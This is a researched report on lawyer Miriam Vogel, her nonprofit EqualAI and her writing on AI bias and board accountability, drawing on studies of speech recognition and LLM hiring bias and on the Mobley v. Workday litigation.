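# Miriam Vogel's op-eds and press commentary on AI bias and accountability

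## Who Miriam Vogel is and where she has published

Miriam Vogel is an American lawyer and former government official who has led EqualAI, a US nonprofit, since 2019. LivePerson, a customer-messaging software company, launched EqualAI in 2018 to reduce unconscious bias in artificial intelligence (AI). The organisation now also promotes AI governance and AI literacy, which means understanding AI well enough to use it, question it and recognise its limits. From April 2022 until sometime in 2025, Vogel also chaired the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created to advise the US president on AI. In articles, interviews and a book, she has argued that unchecked AI spreads discrimination and that companies and their boards must answer for the AI they use. More recently, she has also warned about fear and ignorance of AI.

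### Career before EqualAI

According to a biography from her time as NAIAC chair by Brookings, a Washington think tank, Vogel studied law at Georgetown University, worked as a federal clerk in Denver and practised entertainment and corporate law at Sheppard Mullin in Los Angeles. She then became associate general counsel of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. The biography also lists the two government jobs that bear most on her later arguments. At the White House under President Obama, she led the Equal Pay Task Force, which promoted equal pay for women. At the Justice Department, as Associate Deputy Attorney General, she led the creation of the Implicit Bias Training for Federal Law Enforcement.

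Implicit bias is a stereotype or attitude that affects a person's judgement without their noticing. Training against it rests on the premise that an officer can treat people unequally without meaning to. Vogel applied the same premise to software, telling the magazine Design Week in early 2020 that she had never met anyone who designed a product to discriminate. She had drawn the connection herself when she took the EqualAI job. In LivePerson's announcement, *Former White House Official and Associate Deputy Attorney General Miriam Vogel* (13 December 2018), she described a career spent "identifying and eradicating inequality".

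Her more recent biographies leave this part out. DC Bar's *Miriam Vogel*, written for a 2025 conference, covers her Justice Department work on intellectual property and budgets but omits the bias training and the task force. ASU+GSV Summit's *Miriam Vogel*, written for an education conference, describes EqualAI as enabling wider AI adoption through literacy. Speakers' biographies are short and fitted to their audience, so the omissions are weak evidence that she has changed her mind, but they do indicate how she is now presented to professional audiences.

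### What AI bias means

AI bias means systematic errors or skewed results in an AI system that disadvantage a group of people. A hiring program that misjudges applicants is biased in this sense only if its mistakes fall more heavily on one group.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. A company has records of 1,000 past applicants, 500 men and 500 women, who were equally able. Its managers favoured men, hiring 150 of the men (30%) and 75 of the women (15%). The company now trains a model on these records to estimate each new applicant's chance of being hired, and it deletes names and gender first in the hope of keeping the model neutral.

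However, 200 of the women, and none of the men, mentioned a women's club or college on their CVs. The managers hired 30 of these women, the same 15% rate as for other women. From the remaining 800 applicants they hired 150 men and 45 women, or about 24%. The model therefore learns to associate a women's club or college on a CV with a 15% chance of being hired, and its absence with a 24% chance, so gender still affects its predictions through a different column.

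Suppose the company then interviews only applicants who score above 20%. If the new pool is like the old one, all 200 women who mention a club or college would be ruled out, while every man could still be interviewed. Even the prejudiced managers had hired 30 such women, but with the software none would be hired. An AI audit (a structured check of the system) could expose the fault by submitting the same CV with and without the line about the club and comparing the scores. Comparing the model's scores with the old records would not expose it, because the scores match what the managers did.

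On an undated page titled *Our mission is to work with companies, policy makers and experts*, EqualAI argues that homogeneous teams are more likely to produce biased algorithms. It recommends supporting a more diverse supply of programmers, examining datasets for gaps and testing systems routinely. In the example above, a more diverse team might have noticed the problem sooner, but the records would have been just as skewed, and finding the cause would still have required examining the data or testing the output.

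### EqualAI's founders, members and money

Robert LoCascio, LivePerson's founder and chief executive, launched EqualAI at the Cannes advertising festival on 19 June 2018. In LivePerson's *Business Leaders Call For New Ethical Standards Within AI* (2018), the company said the initiative aimed to end gender bias in the engineering of AI and named eleven supporters, including Jimmy Wales, founder of Wikipedia, and Arianna Huffington, who runs the wellness company Thrive Global. LivePerson had a commercial interest in the subject because it sold automated conversation to brands and needed consumers to trust it. By August 2022 the stated aim had widened to unconscious bias in general, according to LivePerson's *Business leaders commemorate anniversary of EqualAI and its new leadership role* (2022).

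Most of EqualAI's work is with companies and their lawyers. It asks organisations to sign a public pledge to reduce bias in their AI. In January 2021 Sheppard Mullin, Vogel's former employer, became the first law firm to sign. EqualAI also runs a "badge" programme in responsible AI governance, meaning the roles, tests, records and audits by which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. It offers legal education courses and holds events for executives, and Vogel hosts its podcast, *In AI We Trust?*. In January 2025 it announced an AI literacy initiative partly funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and in January 2026 it issued a governance playbook for company boards (EqualAI, 2026).

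EqualAI's *Membership*, also undated, lists Amazon Web Services, M&T Bank, PepsiCo, Priceline, SAS Institute, Starbucks and Verizon as members. Each commits to testing its AI using good practice, such as the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. EqualAI sets no penalty for breaking that commitment.

The members' dues are EqualAI's main income. Siviq, a website that reproduces nonprofit tax filings, carries the organisation's return for 2024:

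| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Membership dues | $500,000 |
| Badge programme | $15,000 |
| Contributions and grants | $27,500 |
| Investment income | $201 |
| Total revenue | $542,701 |
| Total expenses | $823,431 |
| Shortfall | $280,730 |

Dues made up about 92% of revenue. The public copy omits contributors' names and doesn't show how much any one member pays.

EqualAI is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and business leagues rather than charities. Charity Navigator's *EQUALAI INITIATIVE CORP* and the tax return both give its mission as promoting "the common interest of companies that create or use artificial intelligence systems". EqualAI also controls a separate educational charity, the EqualAI Charitable Foundation. EqualAI's board decides which members can vote, and those members elect the directors. LoCascio and LivePerson's general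 counsel, Monica Greenberg, sat on the board until 24 October 2024. Directors that year also included Kathy Baxter, whom EqualAI lists as an AI ethics specialist at the software company Salesforce, and Reggie Townsend of SAS.

Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, gets most of its income from the companies she urges to govern their AI, and some of those companies can vote on who runs it. This arrangement gives her unusual access to executives. It also gives EqualAI a reason to prefer remedies that its members will accept, which may influence her when she recommends voluntary measures.

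### The National AI Advisory Committee

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the Secretary of Commerce to set up NAIAC. The committee advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office on American competitiveness, the state of AI science, the workforce, accountability and legal rights, among other subjects, but its recommendations are not binding. The Department of Commerce appointed the first 27 members for three-year terms, with Vogel as chair and James Manyika of Google as vice chair. *CCC Council Member David Danks Appointed* (Hunter, 2022), a post on the Computing Community Consortium's blog, dates the announcement to 14 April 2022. The committee first met on 4 May.

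Many of the committee's members worked in industry, at companies including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, NVIDIA and Anthropic. Others came from universities, civil society groups and the labour federation AFL-CIO. Townsend and Susan Gonzales, who runs the nonprofit AIandYou, belonged to both the committee and EqualAI's leadership in 2022. Reporters often mention Vogel's role as chair when they quote her, but she did not claim to speak for the government or the committee. At an event that Brookings (2023) held on 26 April 2023, she said that she and her colleagues served in their individual capacity.

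Vogel was still chair in the first days of the second Trump administration, when the committee approved ten recommendations for the new president. The vote took place on 28 January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) quotes her commending the administration for taking up AI so early. The DC Bar biography from later that year calls her a former chair. Her three-year term would have run out in spring 2025, so she probably left then, but no announcement of it has been found. As of July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* listed no scheduled meetings or current members.

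### Articles, interviews and gaps in the record

Two lists cover much of Vogel's earlier press record. WestExec, an advisory firm where she was general counsel, posted short notices of her articles and press appearances between 2019 and 2021. An older copy of EqualAI's *Blog* marks some articles as "Authored by Miriam Vogel" and files many others as news. It gives no dates but appears to run from newest to oldest, so one article in the table below can be roughly dated by its position.

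For later years, this report relies on individual publications, such as the Axios interview *How fear of AI could limit its benefits to a few* (2024) and *It Takes All of Us* (Vogel, 2025), an article for the policy organisation Heartland Forward. Vogel also co-wrote the book *Governing the Machine* (Eitel-Porter, Dongha and Vogel, 2025). Audioboom hosts an undated podcast interview with the journalist Tammy Haddad.

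In the table, "posted" marks the date of a WestExec notice, and the article itself may be older. None of these dates has been checked against the outlet's own page.

| Date | Outlet | Vogel's part | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted 5 November 2019 | Architectural Digest | Quoted | Female-sounding voice assistants | WestExec |
| Posted 6 December 2019 | NBC News | Quoted from a conference | Women and minorities missing from AI development | WestExec |
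| Posted 17 January 2020 | Design Week | Quoted | Unconscious bias in voice assistants | WestExec |
| Posted 14 June 2020 | Thrive Global | Byline | AI bias during the pandemic | WestExec |
| Posted 23 July 2020 | Built In | Quoted | Speech recognition and Black speakers | WestExec |
| Posted 23 March 2021 | ABA Journal | Quoted | Certification of AI governance | WestExec |
| Posted 16 May 2021 | Financial Times | Quoted | Technology companies and the US military | WestExec |
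| 2022 | Harvard Law School | Byline, with Robert G. Eccles | Boards' oversight of AI | EqualAI |
| 2022, before August | World Economic Forum | Byline, with Kay Firth-Butterfield | Advice on responsible AI governance | EqualAI |
| 26 April 2023 | Brookings | Speaker at a public event | NAIAC's draft report | Brookings |
| 5 July 2024 | Axios | Interview | Fear of AI | Axios |
| 28 January 2025 (date of meeting) | FedScoop | Quoted from a NAIAC meeting | Recommendations to President Trump | FedScoop |
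| 28 October 2025 | Bloomsbury | Book, with Ray Eitel-Porter and Paul Dongha | Managing the risks of AI | Eitel-Porter and colleagues |
| 9 December 2025 | Heartland Forward | Byline | AI literacy in Chattanooga, Tennessee | Vogel |
| Undated | Podcast with Tammy Haddad | Interview | AI companies' voluntary commitments | Audioboom |

Vogel also wrote two articles for TechCrunch, "Biased AI perpetuates racial injustice" and "To ensure inclusivity, the Biden administration must double down on AI development initiatives".

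That makes six known articles under her name, two of them with a co-author. Much of the evidence for her views, especially before 2022, therefore comes from brief quotes that reporters chose from longer conversations. Several of the bylined pieces also appeared with organisations close to her own. Huffington, who runs Thrive Global, was a founding member of EqualAI. Firth-Butterfield, then at the World Economic Forum, hosted the podcast with Vogel, according to LivePerson's *Miriam Vogel*. The Heartland Forward article describes an event it held with EqualAI. These outlets were friendly to her, so publication there is little evidence of how her arguments fared with sceptical editors.

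EqualAI's news list needs more caution, because it includes articles that Vogel didn't write and may not appear in. Among them are a New York Times report on an executive order and a Reuters report about a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped because it showed bias against women. The list also has two Fortune articles, neither of which EqualAI credits to Vogel. One is about a lawsuit over the accessibility of Beyoncé's website. The other, "Thousands of Sexist AI Bots Could Be Coming. Here's How We Can Stop Them," is listed below the June 2018 launch announcement, so it probably predates Vogel's arrival. A search found no article under her byline in Fortune or Time, but it was not exhaustive and one may exist.

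## AI bias as a civil rights problem

Between February 2019 and January 2021, Vogel argued that biased AI could reverse gains of the civil rights movement. She reasoned that AI learns from people and from records of what they did, so it can repeat their discrimination. In her view, the teams that build it are too alike to notice, and companies assume its output is neutral and don't check it. She also argued that one system can judge far more people than one prejudiced manager could, so its errors do more harm.

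### How she built the argument

Vogel made an early version of this argument in EqualAI's *A call to action*, a letter to supporters dated 15 February 2019. She called AI "a mirror into the people creating the codes" and the scripts it learns from. She wrote that unconscious bias helps people make quick judgements but can exclude people and ideas if nobody checks it. Her remedy was to bring a wider range of voices and backgrounds into AI development.

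The letter focused mainly on the people who make the software. By June 2020, Vogel was also writing about the history recorded in the data. In a Thrive Global article, she warned that health care programs "may be doubling down on past and current discrimination".

The 2019 letter complained that people had treated AI as "a neutral arbiter". In July 2020, Vogel gave the technology site Built In the example of law firms that wanted to fix their own lack of diversity and were using AI in hiring because they believed it was neutral. If she was right, these firms could have been adding to discrimination.

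Vogel made her point about scale by comparing software with the police officers and agents her bias training was meant for. "Many more lives are impacted by the bias of that black box," she says in the headline of Donaldson's (2019) interview, *Miriam Vogel delivered implicit bias training for Obama*.

Vogel connected these points to civil rights most directly in "Civil Rights 2.0", a short article for Thrive Global. The article, one of seven she is known to have signed, appeared in January 2021, in the week of Martin Luther King Day and President Biden's inauguration. She wrote that AI was helping to decide who got loans, jobs and health care without being tested for bias, and that society must ensure the civil rights movement's gains were "not unwritten in lines of code". Software can violate a law against discrimination many times over in ways that the people affected can't see, but it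 can't repeal the law, so her phrase overstates the danger if taken literally.

Vogel told Design Week, in *Siri, Alexa and unconscious bias*, that she had yet to meet anyone who designed a product to discriminate. Even if designers mean no harm, they are still responsible for bias in their products. In the same interview she said that they should expect human flaws to surface in their AI and "plan around" them. A designer who expects a fault and doesn't test for it is careless. Her remark about intent also had a practical use, since she said that designers often became defensive when told their product might be flawed. It is weak evidence about designers, though, because anyone who did mean to discriminate would be unlikely to tell her.

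### Voice assistants and speech recognition

Voice assistants were Vogel's main example in 2019 and early 2020, and she made two complaints about them. The first was about their female-sounding voices. An Architectural Digest article, which WestExec excerpted in November 2019, cited UNESCO's argument that people prefer such voices because they are used to making requests of women. By not questioning this, Vogel said, "we're teaching our next generation to double down on those stereotypes". She didn't think a gender-neutral voice would be enough, because the assistant's personality mattered too. She also said that the assistants of the time wouldn't make all children less respectful.

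UN News' *Are robots sexist?* reports that UNESCO blamed voice assistants' female names and submissive personalities on the shortage of women in technical teams, which matches Vogel's second step. This harm differs from that of a system that makes more mistakes about one group, because an assistant with a woman's voice could serve every user equally well and still reinforce a stereotype. To show the harm, researchers would need to find that using the assistant changes how people treat women, and Vogel cited no such finding. Live Science's later article *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'* still describes the spread of abuse from assistants to people as a risk to consider.

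Her second complaint, that voice assistants understand some people better than others, is easier to test. Design Week gave accuracy rates of 92% for white American men, 79% for white American women and 69% for mixed-race American women, but named no source. Vogel called the voice assistant "a clue into the bigger system" and warned that a misunderstanding in medical technology could be serious.

Better evidence came out in March 2020, when Koenecke, Nam and colleagues published *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They tested speech-to-text systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black speakers in North Carolina, New York State and Washington, DC, and 42 white speakers in California. They took 2,141 clips from each group, averaging 17 seconds, and matched the two sets by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip.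 They then compared each system's transcript with one made by a person.

They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If a system gets two words wrong in a ten-word sentence and leaves out another, the rate is 30%.

| Word error rate | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five systems | 35% | 19% |
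| Microsoft (most accurate) | 27% | 15% |
| Apple (least accurate) | 45% | 23% |
| Men, average of the five | 41% | 21% |
| Women, average of the five | 30% | 17% |

The gap was even wider among the worst transcripts. The average error rate was above one half for 23% of Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of white speakers' clips.

To find the cause, the researchers compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. Error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers on average, so grammar and vocabulary couldn't explain the gap. The systems were less accurate with Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm, probably because developers had trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers, though the researchers couldn't inspect the companies' training data to confirm this.

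The two groups also came from different parts of the country. John Baugh, a linguist who reviewed the paper before publication, told Built In that he wished the researchers had included white southerners, whom the systems might also misunderstand. The results from Rochester, New York, suggest that dialect matters a good deal. Black speakers there used few features of African American Vernacular English, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

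The study supports Vogel's claim that AI works less well for people who are missing from its data. It didn't examine who built the systems, so it can't support her claim about teams. It also found that the systems transcribed women's speech more accurately than men's, the reverse of Design Week's figures. Vogel told Built In that Black speakers might face unfair evaluations when seeking jobs or promotions. This is plausible where employers use such software, but the researchers measured the accuracy of transcripts and didn't study hiring decisions.

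Speech recognition has improved since then, but the gap hasn't closed. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) gives error rates by ethnicity for nine speech models, and in all nine the rate is highest for Black speakers. One of the most accurate, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 2.8% of words wrong for white speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers. For Whisper-large-v3, the rates were 9.4% and 10.2%. The recordings differ from those of 2020, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, but they show that a model can be much more accurate overall and still make three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers.

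### The pandemic articles

In June 2020 Vogel extended the argument to COVID-19. Companies and hospitals were rushing to adopt AI, and she saw a "perfect storm" for people of colour, who were more likely to catch the virus and lose their jobs and might then face biased software. In Axios' *Fresh concerns about AI bias in the age of COVID-19* (2020), she called the growing reliance on algorithms "the next pandemic".

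Her evidence was uneven. The Thrive Global article covers content moderation, employment and health care. On moderation, she quoted Mark Zuckerberg's admission that Facebook expected more mistakes with fewer human reviewers, and mentioned dangerous advertisements that Facebook had accepted, including one recommending small daily doses of bleach. These were real failures, but they don't show that one group fared worse than another. On employment, she said that people had challenged hiring systems as biased, but gave no case or number. On health care, where the stakes were highest, she wrote about what AI "may be" doing. This was a reasonable warning, but it didn't establish that AI was already denying care to Black patients.

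Vogel's proposals were modest by comparison. She argued that before the public used an AI system for something vital, the company should publicly confirm that it had reviewed the system and that the system met safety requirements and discrimination law. Companies receiving federal relief money, she wrote, should have to give the same assurance. The check would have been quick, as she intended, but a company could have passed it just by making a statement. The hiring system in the women's club example could have passed even if its owner had never tested it.

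### Bias in current language models

There is now much better evidence on hiring, and it complicates her first step. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to offer applicants a phone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs of applicants for entry-level US jobs. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one.

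The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, gave both applicants the same answer in most pairs. It accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, slightly larger than the gap of 1.6 percentage points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large US companies.

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names over white names, by up to 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

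The later models should also have favoured white men if AI simply repeated the past. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed the pattern through the training a model gets after learning from a large body of text. They didn't test this explanation, and their one model from 2023 is weak evidence about that generation as a whole. Still, the results show that a model's bias can change direction, and a preference for Black or female applicants is also AI bias when the applicants are otherwise identical.

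The older pattern also persists. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models that anyone can download, varying the wording of the job advertisement. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" led the models to rate female candidates lower, with an effect size of 0.309 on a scale where 0 means no difference between two sets of scores and 1 means no overlap. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered non-white candidates' scores much more, with effect sizes between 0.646 and 0.758.

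The researchers gave these models an explicit label for the candidate's race or gender and found that the label was the main cause of the differences. Gao and colleagues indicated race only through names, and their models were mostly larger. An employer can't tell from either experiment whether its own system is fair, because the result depends on the model, the instructions and even the job advertisement. This strengthens Vogel's case for testing but weakens her account of where the bias comes from.

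Having a person make the final decision may do little to correct an AI's bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated AI that had racial preferences. Even when the AI was only moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### The case for a pause

Two months after Vogel's letter, Salkever and Wadhwa (2019) took a more pessimistic view in Fortune. *A.I. Bias Isn't the Problem. Our Society Is* also described AI as a reflection, but of society as a whole rather than the people who write the code. They argued that a system that predicts who will become a convict can learn only from past records, which reflect the systemic biases that put more Black people in prison. Removing race wouldn't help, they said, because neighbourhood, family background and schooling would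 stand in for it, and better data would be "exceptionally hard" to find.

They accepted AI for tasks with an objective answer, such as finding a tumour in a scan. For decisions about mortgages, university places, parole or child custody, they wanted to "press pause" until someone could build systems free of bias. Vogel generally wanted companies to test and improve their systems, but in her pandemic article she also praised Amazon, Microsoft and IBM for withdrawing facial recognition from police use for at least a year.

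The weakness in their case is that people would make the decisions during the pause, and the field experiments on hiring show that people discriminate too. Salkever and Wadhwa said that only humans could detect such biases, but an employer can test software with thousands of paired applications, which it can't easily do with its own managers.

Their article may even have encouraged worse decisions. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) asked roughly 500 Americans with management experience whether to adopt AI in two case studies, one on hiring and one on lending. Between the cases, a third of them read the Fortune article, a third read a Harvard Business Review article arguing that algorithms can be less biased than people, and a third read nothing.

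Compared with reading nothing, the Fortune article lowered support for adopting AI by 0.28 standard deviations, while the other article raised it by 0.19. In both cases the AI produced smaller disparities than the process it would replace, although not every participant saw that information. Participants answered a survey about imaginary companies, so real managers might act differently. Vogel warns about bias but says companies can reduce it, and the experiment also didn't test an argument like that.

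### What diverse teams and testing can fix

Salkever and Wadhwa's objection is harder to answer for diverse teams, Vogel's main early remedy. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 engineers build algorithms to predict people's mathematics scores from biographical details. They gave some engineers data from a representative sample and others data from an unrepresentative one. Some of the engineers with unrepresentative data also received a reminder about bias, alone or with technical advice.

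Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women, minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. Reminders made the algorithms more accurate but mostly didn't reduce their bias. Technical advice reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow it.

Diversity helped in another way. Two men's algorithms tended to make the same errors, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions gave better results than averaging two men's. This benefit comes from combining different people's work, whereas Vogel had argued that diverse teams would notice bias. The experiment doesn't rule that out, because the engineers neither chose what to predict nor collected the data, and someone with a different background might object at those stages. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the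 experiment also provides little evidence about those groups.

Whether better data can solve the problem depends on what is wrong with the existing data. If a speech system has heard too few Black speakers, its developer can record more of them. That takes effort. Design Week reported that in Mozilla's volunteer project to collect more varied voices, 46% of the English speakers who gave details were men and 13% were women. If a company's past hiring decisions were unfair, it can train its model on employees' job performance instead, but it will have no performance records for the people it wrongly rejected.

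Accurate data can lead to unequal results when the world they describe is unequal. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs that require an accounting qualification. Because of unequal schooling, 600 people in the first group have it and 300 in the second. A model that correctly identifies every qualified applicant will select 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. A test would flag this result, since US regulators look for discrimination when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's, but the model has made no mistake for its developer to correct. The employer could ask whether the job needs the qualification, or pay for people to get it, though neither step would change the schools. A more diverse team might be quicker to suggest either step.

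## Why companies and their boards should answer for AI

In a January 2022 article for a Harvard Law School forum on corporate governance, Vogel made her case for testing AI to company directors, warning that shareholders might sue them if they ignored the risks. She wrote it with Robert Eccles, a visiting professor at Oxford University's Saïd Business School. Some of the lawsuits they predicted have been filed, but as of May 2026 no court in Delaware, whose law governs most large US companies, had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI.

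### From directors' duties to liability

In *Board Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Oversight* (5 January 2022), Eccles and Vogel base their argument on directors' duties of care and loyalty, which require informed decisions in the company's best interest. These duties give rise to a duty of oversight, which means having a working system for detecting serious risks to the company, and a duty not to delegate that task. Eccles and Vogel argue that boards must therefore oversee AI used in important functions, because it is likely to create such risks. If directors fail to prevent avoidable harm, both they and the company could be liable.

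The argument depends on directors being able to foresee the harm, so Eccles and Vogel try to show that AI bias is already common. They cite studies in which lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black loan applicants than white ones. They also say products for baby boomers often fail because companies aim them at the "elderly", but this example is weaker because they don't say that AI had any part in it.

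They also argue that companies are unprepared. They cite a survey by FICO, a credit-scoring company, and Corinium, a market intelligence firm, in which 65% of respondents' companies couldn't explain specific decisions or predictions by their AI models. Only one-fifth monitored models in use for fairness and ethics, and 73% had struggled to get executive support for prioritizing responsible AI.

The step from the company's liability to the directors' is the weakest. When a company loses a discrimination case, it pays, and shareholders can then sue the directors on its behalf in a derivative suit to recover the loss. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Delaware's Caremark test requires shareholders to show either that the directors failed to set up a reporting system or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Both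 require proof of bad faith.

Carelessness is therefore not enough to fail the Caremark test. As Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains, directors protected from duty-of-care claims can still be liable for disloyalty if they fail that test. A board that reads regular reports on its hiring software and misses a fault has probably been careless at worst. A board that never asks about the software, or reads an audit showing bias and does nothing, is at greater risk of liability. Eccles and Vogel don't mention the bad-faith requirement, so a director reading their article could easily overestimate the personal risk.

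They also argued for acting early because, by the time the law is clear, companies will have combined their AI systems with other programs, making the source of any bias much harder to find. This reason holds whether or not anyone sues.

### Old laws and new technology

Eccles and Vogel expected courts to apply existing law to AI while governments wrote new rules. Their best example is lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by race, sex, age and other characteristics, and requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles people to learn the key factors that lowered their credit score. A lender that can't explain its model's decisions may be unable to give those reasons, and would then break the law even if the model treated every group alike. A rejected borrower could complain about the missing explanation without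 proving bias.

Contract law could apply if a bank licensed a lending algorithm that turned out to discriminate, because the seller may have promised, expressly or by implication, that the product was sound. Where no contract covered the harm, the authors expected people to bring product liability claims, for example that a developer failed to warn them of a danger. They noted that some of these claims don't require proof of negligence.

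They supported this with two cases. In 2013 a federal court in California refused to end a lawsuit over Toyota cars that had allegedly accelerated while the driver was trying to stop. The plaintiffs couldn't identify a precise software or manufacturing defect, but the court held that a reasonable jury could still find for them. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a California appeal court considered injuries on a plane flying on autopilot. It allowed an inference of negligence under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, which covers accidents that don't normally happen unless someone has been careless.

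Both cases support the claim that a company can't escape liability just because a machine was in control or because nobody can find the faulty line of code, though no director had to pay in either case. They are less useful for bias. A plane that injures its passengers has plainly gone wrong, but employers reject qualified applicants every day for lawful reasons. One rejection is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, and an applicant usually needs data on many others to prove it.

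### The five practices applied to a hiring tool

Eccles and Vogel recommended five practices, which they called "good AI hygiene". The table applies them to an invented retailer that buys software to score job applicants from 0 to 100 and interviews those who score at least 70.

| Practice | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| Adopt a governance framework | Requires a review of any AI that affects who gets a job |
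| Name a responsible executive | Puts the head of human resources in charge of the tool and of complaints about it |
| Test at set stages | Tests before buying, before launch and every three months afterwards |
| Document the findings | Records that only 400 of the 5,000 employees in the training data were over 50 |
| Audit routinely | Submits invented applications and compares the scores |

Suppose the auditor submits 500 applications twice, once with continuous employment and once with a one-year gap. The gap lowers the average score by 12 points and pushes 90 applications below 70. This shows that the tool penalises gaps, but not whom the penalty hurts. Among the retailer's latest 1,000 applicants, 80 of the 200 with a disability (40%) have a gap, compared with 120 of the 800 without a disability (15%). Disabled applicants are therefore much more likely to be penalised.

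The five practices would help the retailer find this fault and give someone the job of dealing with it. But Eccles and Vogel didn't say how bad a result must be before a company should stop using a tool. They also advised using outside auditors directed by the board and its lawyers, and said the audits would give the company a good record of its intent if someone sued. That record would help directors answer a charge of bad faith, but it could also hurt them, since an audit that revealed bias would prove that they knew about it.

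Vogel repeated most of this advice to managers six months later in *5 ways to avoid artificial intelligence bias with 'responsible AI'* (Firth-Butterfield and Vogel, 2022). The article kept the framework, named executive, testing, documents and audits, and added a statement of principles, staff training and a mandatory questionnaire for teams designing or launching an AI product. An ethics committee could review a product that scored badly, though each company would still choose its own passing score. Three years earlier, Vogel's co-author Kay Firth-Butterfield, then head of machine learning at the World Economic Forum, told Fortune (2019) that many boards "didn't really understand A.I." and had no tools for making decisions about it.

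### Pledges, certificates and the board playbook

Vogel relied more on public promises before she turned to directors' duties. In March 2021 she told the ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers, that EqualAI hoped eventually to launch a certification programme for responsible AI governance. According to WestExec's excerpt, EqualAI's public pledge would serve in the meantime.

Two months later she commented in a Financial Times article on technology companies and the US military. Microsoft and Amazon had withheld facial recognition from police forces and asked Congress to regulate it. Vogel saw "battle lines being drawn", with companies using their mission statements to say which policies they supported. Employees and customers can use these statements to hold a company accountable, although the company can rewrite them at any time.

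By July 2022 EqualAI was running the certification programme as a badge for senior executives. An executive who completes it may govern AI better, but the certificate doesn't show that the executive's company has tested its hiring software or that the software passed.

EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026), written with lawyers from WilmerHale, goes further than the 2022 articles. It has four steps: finding out where the company uses AI and how risky each use is, deciding who on the board will oversee AI, checking that management has suitable rules, and training people. The rules should cover "go/no-go decisions" before launch and the safe withdrawal of systems, which would fill part of the gap in the five practices. The retailer would have to decide in advance how much risk to accept, although EqualAI leaves that choice to the company.

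The playbook also describes directors' legal duty more carefully, as a good-faith effort to have systems that identify the most important legal risks. Vogel uses stronger language in her quote there, calling AI governance "a legal and business imperative" that boards need in order to avoid "costly liability".

Its survey figures suggest that boards are discussing AI more but still do little to check how their companies use it. In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors, 62% of directors said their boards set aside time to discuss AI, up from 28% in 2023. Only 23% of boards had audited where their company used AI. The playbook also reports that 36% of boards had adopted an AI governance framework and 6% had set metrics for management to report. Without such metrics, a board would struggle to notice a problem like the retailer's.

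Eccles and Vogel had presented AI governance as part of ESG, the environmental, social and governance factors used to judge companies and investments. They said ESG influenced more than $30 trillion of investment a year and called established ESG programmes a "natural home" for AI governance. Since then, ESG has become a political target in the United States, and several Republican-led states have restricted its use in managing public money. ESG doesn't appear in the playbook's four steps, which are justified by legal risk and competitive advantage. A board hostile to ESG could also accept those reasons.

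### What the courts have decided about hiring software

The leading case so far is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells human resources software, including tools that compare applicants' skills with a job posting. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case, finding it plausible that Workday's software took part in employers' decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

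Mobley's age claim relies on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. He must show a significant difference in outcomes, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the difference. The rule fits Vogel's view that most bias in AI is unintentional, but proving a claim under it requires much more evidence than warning that a tool might be biased.

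Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together. It allowed Mobley to notify other applicants and invite them to join, but didn't find that Workday had discriminated. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the test Mobley had to meet as a "low bar".

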